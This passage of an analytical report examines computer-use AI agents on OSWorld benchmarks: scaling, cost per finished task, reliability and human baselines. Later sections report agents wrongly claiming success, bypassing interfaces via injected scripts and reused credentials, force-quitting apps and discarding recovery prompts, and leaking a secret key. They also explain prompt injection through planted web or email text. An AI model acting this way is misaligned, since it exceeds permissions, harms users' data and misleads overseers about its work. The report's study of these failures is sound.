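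The remaining gap of about 0.7 units is between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at its original score. Between those two models, the score on GDPval, a test of professional knowledge work, stayed at 70.9%, and the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by only 1.2 points. A forecast based on either benchmark would have missed the improvement in computer use.

Targeted training is the most natural explanation for the jump, and OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with "native computer-use capabilities". But the training seems to have corrected a particular weakness: GPT-5.2 probably struggled most when it had only screenshots to work from. Scores on WebArena-Verified, where the models could also read the structure of each page as text, hardly changed. The size of the jump also suggests this, since o3 gained about as much (1.25 units) when the Jedi system took over its clicking.

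Claude Opus 5 is a milder case. Anthropic describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, but its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is higher, at 70.6% compared with 66.1%. Fable 5 leads by 2.6 points on OSWorld-Verified.

General ability can also appear to improve faster than computer use when the computer-use benchmark is close to its ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% and Opus 4.8 at 49.8%. On OSWorld-Verified, it lists them at 85.0% and 83.4%. In ability units, Mythos 5 leads by 0.37 on the first test and 0.12 on the second. If a tenth of OSWorld tasks are impossible to pass, the second lead becomes 0.30, and most of the difference between the two leads disappears.

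### What developers don't publish

The leading laboratories do not publish the information needed to separate the effect of a stronger base model from that of RL. Outsiders would need to know whether a new model comes from a new pre-training run, how much compute each stage used, and how the model scored before and after its computer-use training.

Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training lists broad types of data and says that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pre-training, but it gives no amounts of compute. The system card says that Opus 5 had no specific training for cybersecurity and that its skills there probably reflect general gains. The section on OSWorld 2.0 contains no similar statement.

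The best public substitute comes from the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues trained in *CUA-Gym*. The larger model has about eleven times as many parameters and was 0.32 units ahead on OSWorld-Verified before that training. Fine-tuning and RL then added 0.48 units to the larger model and 0.31 to the smaller one.

A stronger base model therefore seems both to start higher and to learn more from the same kind of training. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, but it suggests that even a developer with all the data may be unable to divide a score neatly between base strength and RL.

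### How fast are the inputs growing?

Base models improve because developers use more training compute and use it more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute grows about fourfold a year.

Estimates of efficiency vary much more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to compute growing 7-fold to 21-fold a year. The estimate predates the large expansion of RL, so it may not describe current training well.

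Because this range is so wide, extrapolating from measured capability is easier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, using a formula much like the ability formula given earlier. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year.

Over roughly the same period, the Claude models in the first table gained about 1.5 units a year on OSWorld-Verified, or around 0.1 units for each point on the index. Some of that was a one-time gain from more accurate clicking. If clicking contributed one of the 2.2 units gained in total, the remaining rate is about 0.8 units a year. The true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.5, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had some skill at clicking and so had less to gain.

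These rates would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.4's score. OpenAI released it about three months after GPT-5.2, which scored 47.3%. At 0.8 to 1.5 units a year, GPT-5.4 would have scored between 52% and 56%, but it scored 75.0%.

The same rates work much better for the best score from any developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 62.9%, so GPT-5.4's result five months later was a rise of 0.57 units, or about 1.3 a year. Most of OpenAI's own gain was catching up with a competitor. A forecast of the best score is therefore less affected by one company's targeted training than a forecast for that company's next model, though it could still miss a jump in a skill that every developer had neglected, such as knowing when to ask the user.

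## What does more inference compute buy, and at what price?

Users can get better results from an existing model by paying for longer reasoning, more steps or several attempts at each task.

### Choosing among several attempts

An agent that fails a task once may succeed on the next try, so repeated attempts help if something can pick out the good ones. The Agent S3 system does this with a method that *Surfer 2* (2025) calls behaviour best-of-N and that its developers now call Behavior Judge. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, describe how it works:

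1. The harness starts several copies of the machine in the same state, and an agent attempts the task on each one.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. If the action was a click, the harness marks the spot on the first screenshot and enlarges the same area of the second. This helps the model notice, for example, that a click on "Save" missed.
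3. These notes, together with the attempt's first and last screenshots, form a short narrative of what the agent did.
4. A judge model reads all the narratives at once and picks the best attempt, citing the notes as evidence.

GPT-5 completed 62.6% of OSWorld tasks on average with a single attempt, and choosing among ten attempts raised this to 69.9%. The smaller GPT-5 Mini rose from 49.8% to 60.2%. When a judge instead scored each of GPT-5 Mini's attempts separately and the highest-scoring one was chosen, the success rate was only 50.4%, so comparing the attempts directly seems to matter a good deal. Choosing among three attempts also added 6.4 points on a set of Windows tasks and 3.5 points on Android.

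The judge's accuracy limits the gain. On 159 of the 361 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures. The judge picked a success on 78.4% of these tasks, compared with about 62% for a random choice. The figures imply that all ten attempts failed on about a fifth of the 361 tasks, so even a perfect judge could have reached an overall success rate of only about 79%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the 35 choices that OSWorld's scripts had marked wrong and decided that most were acceptable, which raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they reviewed only the apparent errors, so the check could only raise the figure.

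A stronger judge can help a weaker agent. A small Qwen model succeeded on 33.3% of tasks alone, 40.9% when it also judged its own attempts, and 51.5% when GPT-5 wrote the narratives and judged them. The 51.5% is still well below GPT-5's score when it does the tasks itself.

Returns diminish quickly. Going from two to five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised the result from 71.6% to 72.6%. At small step budgets, a single agent did best, because dividing the steps among several attempts left each attempt with too few to finish.

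The extra attempts are also expensive for such short tasks. One GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72 on average. Ten attempts with narratives and judging cost roughly $7.30 to $8.30, depending on whether the published cost of writing narratives covers one attempt or all ten. Each additional finished task therefore cost about $90 to $105, and a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes.

### Work that can't be repeated

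Best-of-N needs every attempt to start from the same state and leave the others undisturbed. A developer can arrange this by copying a virtual machine, but can't copy outside services such as the user's bank. If ten agents each submit an expense claim, choosing the best claim doesn't withdraw the other nine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list email, cloud storage and shopping carts as shared services where attempts could interfere with one another.

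Agents can still attempt some of this work several times in parallel. Ten agents could each draft a spreadsheet on a separate machine, and the harness could give the user only the best version. But this requires separating the steps that can be repeated from those that can happen only once. This is hard in many office tasks, because an agent learns what to do next only after a real system responds to its last action.

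GTA1 avoids the problem by generating several possible actions at each step and running only the one it chooses. This is safer with real accounts, but the agent follows a single route through the task. If that route is bad, there is no other complete attempt to use instead.

### The token curve on long tasks

On OSWorld 2.0, agents that write more tokens tend to finish more tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* puts GPT-5.5 at about 14% binary completion with 37,000 output tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.7 at 18.2% with 150,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.5% with 225,000. Partial scores differ less, at about 49% for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 54.8% for Opus 4.8.

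*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that each additional percentage point of completion takes about 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens near the top of this range. But these three points come from three different models, so they don't form a scaling curve. They don't show what GPT-5.5 would achieve with 225,000 tokens, or how much Opus 4.8 would lose with 37,000. The differences are also small. GPT-5.5 finished 14 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.8 finished about 22.

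Results for one model under different settings are a better guide.

### More steps

The next table compares step limits for three models at their highest or near-highest reasoning effort. The scores and costs come from Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. It appears to list the costs of the shorter runs as totals for all 108 tasks, so the table shows those totals divided by 108 to give the cost per task.

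| Model | Step limit | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 13.0% | 46.7% | $17.4 | $134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 300 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | $196 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% | $9.5 | $207 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 | 13.0% | 39.8% | $22.9 | $176 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 | $258 |
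| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 150 | 4.6% | 20.0% | $7.4 | $161 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 6.5% | 35.8% | $15.9 | $245 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 | $269 |

GPT-5.5 finished no more tasks with 500 steps than with 150. It uses only about 95 steps per task, partly because it batches its actions, so it rarely reaches the limit. *OSWORLD 2.0* classified the behaviour in each attempt, using labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified. A lack of steps or time was a major problem in only one of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts. In 90 of them, the agent stopped or reported success with important work still to do, which a higher limit can't prevent.

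Raising Opus 4.7's limit from 150 to 300 steps increased the number of finished tasks from 5 to 14. Raising it again to 500 added about $1,400 to the cost of the whole run and produced only one more finished task, although the partial score rose by nine points. Yutori's own figures for its agent, Navigator n2, show a similar pattern. Its partial score rose from 45.5% at 150 steps to 62.0% at 300, and then to only 65.2% at 500.

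More steps therefore help until the agent has enough to carry out its plan. After that, it needs to notice what it has missed.

### Longer reasoning

The most informative test of longer reasoning is a set of runs with Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels, which control how much the model thinks. Snorkel AI lists two results per level, possibly from different releases of the benchmark. The table assumes that they can be separated by partial score.

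| Effort | Lower series, binary | Lower series, partial | Higher series, binary | Higher series, partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 22.3% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 25.3% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| High | 29.0% | 63.8% | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| Extra high | 30.2% | 67.7% | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Maximum | 31.4% | 68.3% | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Opus 5 benefits from thinking longer. Raising effort from low to maximum increases its binary completion by 9 points in the lower series and 25 in the higher one, or about 0.5 and 1.2 of the ability units used earlier. Partial scores rise by 13 and 19 points, much more than one would expect from comparing GPT-5.5 with the older Opus models.

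The two series support different conclusions about whether the gains are running out. Going from high to maximum effort adds only 2.4 points of binary completion in the lower series but 7.4 in the higher one, with a drop in between. Several percentages in the higher series don't match a whole number of tasks out of 108, so those runs may have left some tasks out. Snorkel AI doesn't report tokens or costs for any of the runs, so it isn't possible to work out the price of the improvement.

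The older Sonnet 4.6 gained less. Going from medium to maximum effort raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% and its cost per task from $14.4 to $22.3, but it finished nine tasks instead of ten. Newer models may benefit more from extra reasoning, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### The cost of a finished task

When most attempts fail, the cost per attempt understates the cost of a completed task. Dividing the cost per attempt by the fraction of attempts that fully complete the task gives the average cost per completed task.

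| Agent | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per finished task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | $14.4 | 9.3% | $155 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.4 | 4.6% | $52 |

Assuming a skilled person's time costs $50 an hour, including overheads, the median 1.6-hour task costs $80 by hand. Opus 4.8 costs more than four times as much. This comparison slightly understates the agents' relative cost, because they finish more of the short tasks than the long ones. Based on the time bands in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the tasks that Opus 4.7 finished would take a person about 70 minutes on average and cost about $58.

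MiniMax M3 looks cheap at $52, but it fails 95% of the time, and someone has to find out which 5% of its results are usable. The agents' own reports don't help much, since they so often report success too early. Suppose a person checks every result and redoes the failures by hand. The average saving per task is then:

saving = p × w × h − a − w × c

Here p is the share of tasks the agent finishes, w is the person's hourly cost, h is the number of hours the task takes by hand, a is the cost of the attempt, and c is the number of hours needed to check it. Fifteen minutes of checking seems reasonable for these tasks, as it allows about half a minute for each of the 27 things the benchmark checks.

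With those assumptions, Opus 4.8 saves $16.50 of human work per task but costs $72.40 to run and $12.50 to check, a net loss of about $68. GPT-5.5 loses about $28 per task and MiniMax M3 about $11.

Cheaper computation alone wouldn't fix this, because reliability affects the economics at least as much as price does. If Opus 4.8 cost a tenth as much, it would still lose about $3 per task. Even a free agent would have to finish 16% of tasks to cover the cost of checking. At Claude Fable 5.1's reported success rate of 41.7%, an attempt could cost up to $21 before it lost money, and at 90%, up to about $60.

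The formula leaves out the value of half-finished tasks. A person may be able to complete one faster than starting again, which would make the agent more valuable. The formula also leaves out the harm from failed attempts that do damage and from the errors that will get past the person checking. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent published a secret access key while uploading a project, and a mistake like that could cost far more than the attempt saved.

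### Time

Early agents were much slower than people on short tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. Double-spacing two paragraphs took the agent 12 minutes, while a typical user would need less than 30 seconds. Creating a restricted user account took it over 40 minutes.

Planning the next action and reviewing the last one took between 75% and 94% of the time. Both involve calls to a large model, and the calls get slower as the task goes on because each one includes the history of all earlier steps. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

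Abhyankar and colleagues also recorded how a person would complete each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and compared these routes with the recorded attempts of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. One agent had a success rate of 42.5% but scored 17.4% on a strict measure that also took efficiency into account.

Better harnesses have removed some of the delay. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S2 averaged 39 minutes per task with GPT-5. Agent S3, which dropped a separate planning layer and added code tools, averaged 15 minutes with the same model and succeeded more often.

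Newer models also work faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Both are below the human median of 96 minutes, though OpenAI's times come from a simulation and its Astra score covers only the offline tasks. For unattended work, 40 minutes is usually acceptable, and a company can run many agents at the same time. The time a person spends checking the results will often matter more than the agent's speed.

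### Do falling prices make inference compute a lasting driver?

If computation keeps getting cheaper, users can afford more of it for each task. But a task can cost more even as the price of a token falls, because newer agents may use more tokens. With batched actions, Opus 4.8 generated about 50% more tokens per task than Opus 4.7 and cost more than twice as much per task. The cost per finished task rose from $185 to $351.

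OpenAI describes the opposite trend for GPT-6 Astra. The company says it trained the model to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which lowers the cost per task. The model's list price starts at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's claim covers professional work and coding in general, so it doesn't establish a lower cost on OSWorld 2.0.

Output tokens also account for only part of the cost of a task. At Astra's prices, the 224,000 tokens that Opus 4.8 generates per task would cost about $11, a small part of its $72 total. Unless Opus 4.8's output tokens cost several times as much as Astra's, most of the money is spent on input, because the model repeatedly processes screenshots and earlier steps. Shortening that history, or charging less for the parts the model has already processed, could therefore reduce costs more than cheaper output would.

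The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has probably fallen much faster than the cost of using the best model. Snorkel AI's leaderboard now lists MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 26.9% binary completion, above Opus 4.8's 20.6%. It doesn't list a cost for M3.1 Flash, but the earlier MiniMax M3 cost $2.40 per task. Even if M3.1 Flash costs five times as much, it would cost about $45 per completed task, roughly an eighth of the cost with Opus 4.8 in June. This is a guess about one model, and the two runs may have used different releases of the benchmark, so we can't use it to estimate an annual rate of decline.

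If the cost of the same work fell tenfold in a year, users could run ten attempts for the price of one. At the rate measured for GPT-5 on OSWorld, the extra attempts would add about 0.33 units of ability, compared with the roughly 0.8 to 1.5 units a year that new models have been adding. Another tenfold fall in cost would presumably add less, because more attempts don't help with tasks the agent never completes.

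Longer reasoning may produce larger gains. On the mathematics test discussed earlier, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's ability by about 2.8 units, or 1.4 for each tenfold increase. The Opus 5 results show that longer reasoning improves computer use too, but they don't include token counts, so we can't tell whether the rate is similar.

Reported scores already include much of the gain from longer reasoning, because developers usually report results at or near maximum effort. Adding a separate gain from longer reasoning to the trend in these scores would therefore count some of the same progress twice. Best-of-N selection is easier to add separately, since most single-model scores come from one attempt per task, but the addition should be small and apply only to work that an agent can safely repeat.

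## What does passing the human baseline show about unattended work?

The best agents now score well above the 72.36% that human testers reached on OSWorld. Whether this means a company can let such an agent do a person's computer work unsupervised depends on who the testers were and how often an agent with a high average score fails without anyone noticing.

### Where the 72% comes from

*OSWorld* reports that its testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. The median task took them about two minutes, but many took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of the extra time learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Under the same conditions, people got 88% of 100 WebArena tasks right, and those tasks need only a browser. Unfamiliar software may explain the gap between the two scores, but the WebArena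 tasks were also shorter, which could account for some of it.

*OSWorld* doesn't analyse why people failed tasks, but Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mix of ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and weak motivation. One instruction asks for "the first textbox" on a slide to be aligned to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers found the task hopelessly ambiguous, and the other guessed the intended answer. The reviewers found tasks less ambiguous the better they knew the conventions for slides, images or code, so an experienced office worker would probably do better than the students.

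The human baseline of 72% is not a ceiling either. Two of the benchmark's authors tried each task they hadn't written and sent problems back for correction, so the team meant every task to be within reach of a careful person. One system has since scored 90.2% on the repaired version, which shows that most of the tasks are.

The students and today's agents also took different versions of the test. In the four before-and-after comparisons discussed earlier, the 2025 repairs multiplied scores by 1.07 on average and by 1.17 at most. Multiplying the students' score by these factors gives about 77% and 85%. The best single models passed the students' original score in March 2026, the lower adjusted score in April, and the higher one only in the summer. Both adjustments are probably too large, because some of the repaired faults came from websites that changed after the students had finished.

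Even skilled testers can produce a low baseline. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited professionals with about five years of experience for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They succeeded in 95% of their attempts at short tasks but only 51% at longer ones. In an essay on the study, Epoch AI notes that many of the failures came from people who lacked the right expertise or gave up, partly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. A human baseline therefore depends on recruitment and pay as well as ability.

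### What scores above 80% establish

Epoch AI's review concludes that a near-perfect OSWorld score would show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs on Linux. A typical task is adding page numbers to a document. Scores of 80% to 90% support most of that claim and show that agents have largely overcome the weaknesses they had in 2024.

An agent that passes the human baseline on OSWorld is useful for small chores whose results a person can check at a glance. But most OSWorld tasks are small parts of a larger activity. Someone has already opened the right file, decided what needs doing and described it in a sentence, and someone will presumably look at the result.

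OSWorld 2.0 gives agents much more of the work to do, but it reports only human times, not a measured human success rate. Two annotators gave a time range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours. The team took the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints, so midpoints of 60 and 135 minutes give 90. Two people also completed each task before release. Their success shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often a newcomer would pass, because they could have faulty tasks revised.

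A newcomer would certainly fall short of 100%. On the earlier estimate, someone who got 98% of the checks right would complete only 58% of the tasks. The 41.7% reported for Claude Fable 5.1 may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks. Until someone tests people under the same conditions, there is no firm basis for claiming either that agents have passed them on this benchmark or that agents remain far behind.

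Human completion times are also an imperfect guide to what agents find easy. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses the average partial scores of five models to judge how hard agents found the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour. Only 11% of these tasks were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. The percentages fit a group of only nine tasks, so the exact shares mean little. Some of the causes are still clear, since agents have trouble with the moving pop-up described earlier and with checking an edited video, and a person handles both easily.

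### Ten tasks in a row

An agent that completes 85% of its tasks has only about a 20% chance of completing all of ten tasks (0.85^10), assuming the outcomes are independent. To have a 90% chance, it would need to complete about 99% of its tasks.

Real failures aren't independent, because the tasks a user gives an agent on the same day tend to share software, files and accounts. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks in programs it handles well and 45% in the rest. Four in five users work only in the first kind of program, and the others work only in the second. The agent's average is still 85%, but the chance that a randomly chosen user sees ten successes in a row is now 48%, because most users rarely see a failure. The other users see, on average, more than five failures in every ten tasks.

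Dependence can also make things worse. If the agent saves a wrong exchange rate to a file in the first task, every later task that uses the file may be wrong too, even if the agent makes no other mistakes. Benchmarks don't measure this because they restore the machine to a clean state before each task.

Repeating each task shows how much of an agent's average score comes from tasks it can always do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of OSWorld tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

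They also ran three agents three times each. The last column below shows what would happen if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

| Agent | Average of single attempts | Success in all three | All three, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

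Agents are much more consistent than simple multiplication predicts, because they find some tasks easy every time and others impossible every time. But all three lose a noticeable part of their score. The best of them loses the smallest share, about an eighth, so reliability may improve along with the average. If Claude Fable 5 lost the same share of its 86.0% score on OSWorld, it would complete about 75% of tasks three times out of three. That is a guess, since Fable 5 may be more consistent than Sonnet 4.6.

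The students scored 72.36%, but there is no equivalent figure for their repeated attempts. People are inconsistent too, but someone who has worked out how to do a task usually remembers the method. An agent starts from scratch each time unless its harness stores what worked.

### Why an agent fails at a task it can do

Part of the inconsistency comes from vague instructions, which an agent may interpret differently from one attempt to the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state what the checking scripts require. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a smaller gain for Kimi.

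Feedback during the work helped more. In another experiment, a language model played a user who explained what was wrong with a failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times. Success in all three runs reached 63.2% for GPT-5 and 70.6% for Claude. The test was generous because the simulated user had information from the scoring. Nobody tells an unattended agent that it has failed, and a real user may not find out until much later.

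Removing randomness is a less promising remedy. When the researchers made three smaller models always choose their most likely next word, two became more reliable and one became less so. Cosmetic differences in the environment also lowered the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. An agent that follows the same steps every time can therefore still fail when a window looks slightly different.

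The third cause is the choice of plan. Some routes through a task are more fragile than others, and an agent may pick a different one each time. GPT-5 started from the clarified instructions, and after two rounds of building a plan from its earlier attempts, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for code led to changes that the screenshots didn't show, which made the feedback on its attempts incomplete. They told the planner which attempts had succeeded, which a deployed system would have to work out for itself.

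Later results show the same instability with newer models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 agent tasks five times. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Scores varied little on most tasks but widely on a minority. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, Claude Opus 5 got full marks on one task when the instruction was in English or French and zero when it was in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or Thai. On another task, it passed in Japanese, Spanish and Thai but failed in English. No language did consistently better, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of this, but a user would still see the same request succeed or fail for no obvious reason.

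### How agents fail on long tasks

When agents fail on OSWorld 2.0, they usually produce a result that looks finished but is wrong somewhere, rather than doing nothing. The table shows how often certain problems appeared in 108 attempts by each of two models. An attempt can have several of these problems, and they didn't necessarily cause the failure.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
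| Plausible result that misses a requirement | 92 | 91 |
| Stopped early or wrongly reported success | 90 | 86 |
| Repeated retries or checks without progress | 61 | 98 |
| Drifted from the plan or the instruction | 52 | 58 |
| Possible mismatch with the scoring or environment | 46 | 43 |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 |

For unattended work, the second row matters most. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks and stopped too early on 90, so when it treated a task as finished, it was right only about one time in seven. The figure for Opus 4.7 is similar. A message that the task is complete is therefore almost useless on tasks of this difficulty. Newer models complete more tasks, which should make the message more informative, but completion rates alone don't show whether they have become better at noticing their own failures.

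One task shows how agents lose track of changing instructions. A manager posts budget rules and approved vendors in a team chat, and the agent has to fill in a purchase order. While the agent works, one message makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that read the chat only at the start will follow the old rules. Even agents that see the later messages often fail to go back and correct what they already entered.

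In another task, an applicant for a visa document has a bank certificate for $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should stop and ask. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate, checked it and then submitted. It still lost marks because the checker compared the answers incorrectly. This is one reason to take the fifth row of the table seriously, since some of the recorded failures were probably caused by faults in the benchmark.

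Agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair. Since five attempts in six ended in a result that missed a requirement, it is more likely that the agents didn't notice their errors than that there was little to fix.

*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of hidden information. The scores only partly support this. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks that require unstated information, slightly above its overall 49.1%. It did worse on tasks that require following a tutorial (43.2%) or visual precision (43.9%). The paper bases its conclusion on reading individual attempts to find what stopped the agent, which is in principle a better method than comparing scores because each task combines several difficulties. But some doubt remains about whether better memory alone would raise completion as much as the paper implies.

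### Shortcuts and side effects

An agent can also complete a task by a method that the user wouldn't have allowed, without the result revealing it. One OSWorld 2.0 task, meant to test quick reactions, is the dinosaur game that Chrome offers when a computer is offline. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script into the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. This is harmless in a game, but in a payroll system the same method would bypass any warnings and confirmations the designers had put on the screen.

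*OSWORLD 2.0* looked for this kind of behaviour in all 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agent went around the visible interface in 72 attempts (33%), 45 by Opus 4.7 and 27 by GPT-5.5. Most of the difference comes from changes to the operating system's settings or software, which Opus 4.7 made in 35 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 6. The models forced programs to close about equally often, in 12 and 11 attempts, and reused the login credentials of an open session in 5 and 7. In a further category, the agents read hidden data from browsers or application databases in 14% of attempts.

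These counts don't measure harm, which depends on whether the agent had permission and whether the step can be undone. A user may be happy for an agent to install a package or read a web page's underlying data, and many office workers would do the same if they knew how. But one agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and then dismissed the document recovery prompt, which could destroy work unrelated to the task.

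The benchmark also includes eight checks for damage such as leaked passwords, corrupted documents, full disks and weakened security settings. The team applied these checks to some of the tasks, including the one that produced the leaked access key mentioned earlier. In another case, an agent saw that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and the disk then filled up completely. Such damage may not lower the completion score. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes individual cases but gives no overall rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

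### Instructions from an attacker

An attacker can also cause trouble by planting instructions where the agent will read them, for example in white text on a web page or in an email with a request to forward the latest invoices. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen in one input and has to determine from wording and context which instructions to follow.

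None of OSWorld 2.0's eight safety checks tests for this kind of attack. The 2024 benchmark AgentDojo was built to do so, but a good score on ordinary computer tasks is no evidence of resistance. Skill at ordinary tasks could even make an agent more vulnerable. In the purchase-order task, a good agent has to notice a chat message that arrives halfway through and change its plan to match. An attacker wants the agent to respond to a planted message in the same way. The agent needs to keep following new instructions from the manager while ignoring a stranger's, even when the stranger's message looks more urgent.

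Averages are especially misleading here because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If an agent obeyed one planted instruction in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. For instance, an agent that can read email but can't send it can't forward the invoices by email. But such limits also rule out some of the work that would make an unattended agent valuable.

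### Professional work and users' own tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tries to represent paid work by matching its tasks to occupations and weighting them by total wages. Document preparation makes up 23.8% of the wage-weighted value, software and databases 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis 16.3%. These shares show which jobs the tasks resemble, but an agent that completes 40% of the tasks can't necessarily do 40% of those jobs.

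About 90% of the tasks also came from people outside those jobs, trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners yielded good ideas but cost too much to use widely. The benchmark may therefore miss difficulties that only someone in the job would know about.

Agents' Last Exam takes its tasks from professional work with verifiable results, but it tests computer use less directly. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, and agents can also use commands, code and direct connections to other programs. An agent could therefore improve its score a good deal by getting better at programming. A forecast of unattended computer use would need the results for the graphical tasks alone.

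*Computer Agent Arena* comes closer to everyday use because its tasks come from users. Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 people. The models they tested are well out of date, so the success rates given earlier are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Most participants were also paid, and may have made up requests that they wouldn't really have given an agent.

The reasons agents failed will probably stay relevant for longer. Agents with extra tools often chose the wrong one or used it badly, and agents in general forgot earlier information and asked too few questions. Users preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes and asked sensible questions, even when these agents completed about as many tasks as the others. When several people judged the same attempts, they agreed somewhat less about whether an agent had acted safely than about whether it had succeeded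 (0.68 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). A company that wants to leave agents unattended would have to decide what conduct is acceptable before it could test for it.

These preferences also make product usage hard to interpret. People who keep using an agent may be watching it, answering its questions and repairing its work, so growing use could reflect good cooperation rather than good unattended performance. Better measures would be how often users accept a result without changes, how often they step in, and how many errors they discover later.

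Even an agent that passed all these tests would lack much of the knowledge a person brings to a job. In an essay, Epoch AI asks why AI models hadn't taken over email, although they could already write a good one in seconds. Its author went through messages he had received and found that most replies depended on something a model didn't know, such as whether he wanted a job, what he had said in an earlier conversation or when he was free. An agent with access to his calendar could see when he was free, but the rest would require records of conversations and preferences that many people don't keep, or would hesitate to share with an agent that strangers can also write to.

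## How well have forecasts of computer-use progress done?

Several groups published dated forecasts of OSWorld scores for 2025 and early 2026. Most came fairly close, but some may have done so partly by luck, because repairs to the benchmark and repeated attempts raised the scores.

### The best OSWorld score of 2025

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI progress. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). It asked respondents to predict the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. The survey form listed the best score so far as 24.5%, from a harness called OSCAR that used GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 22.0% using only screenshots.

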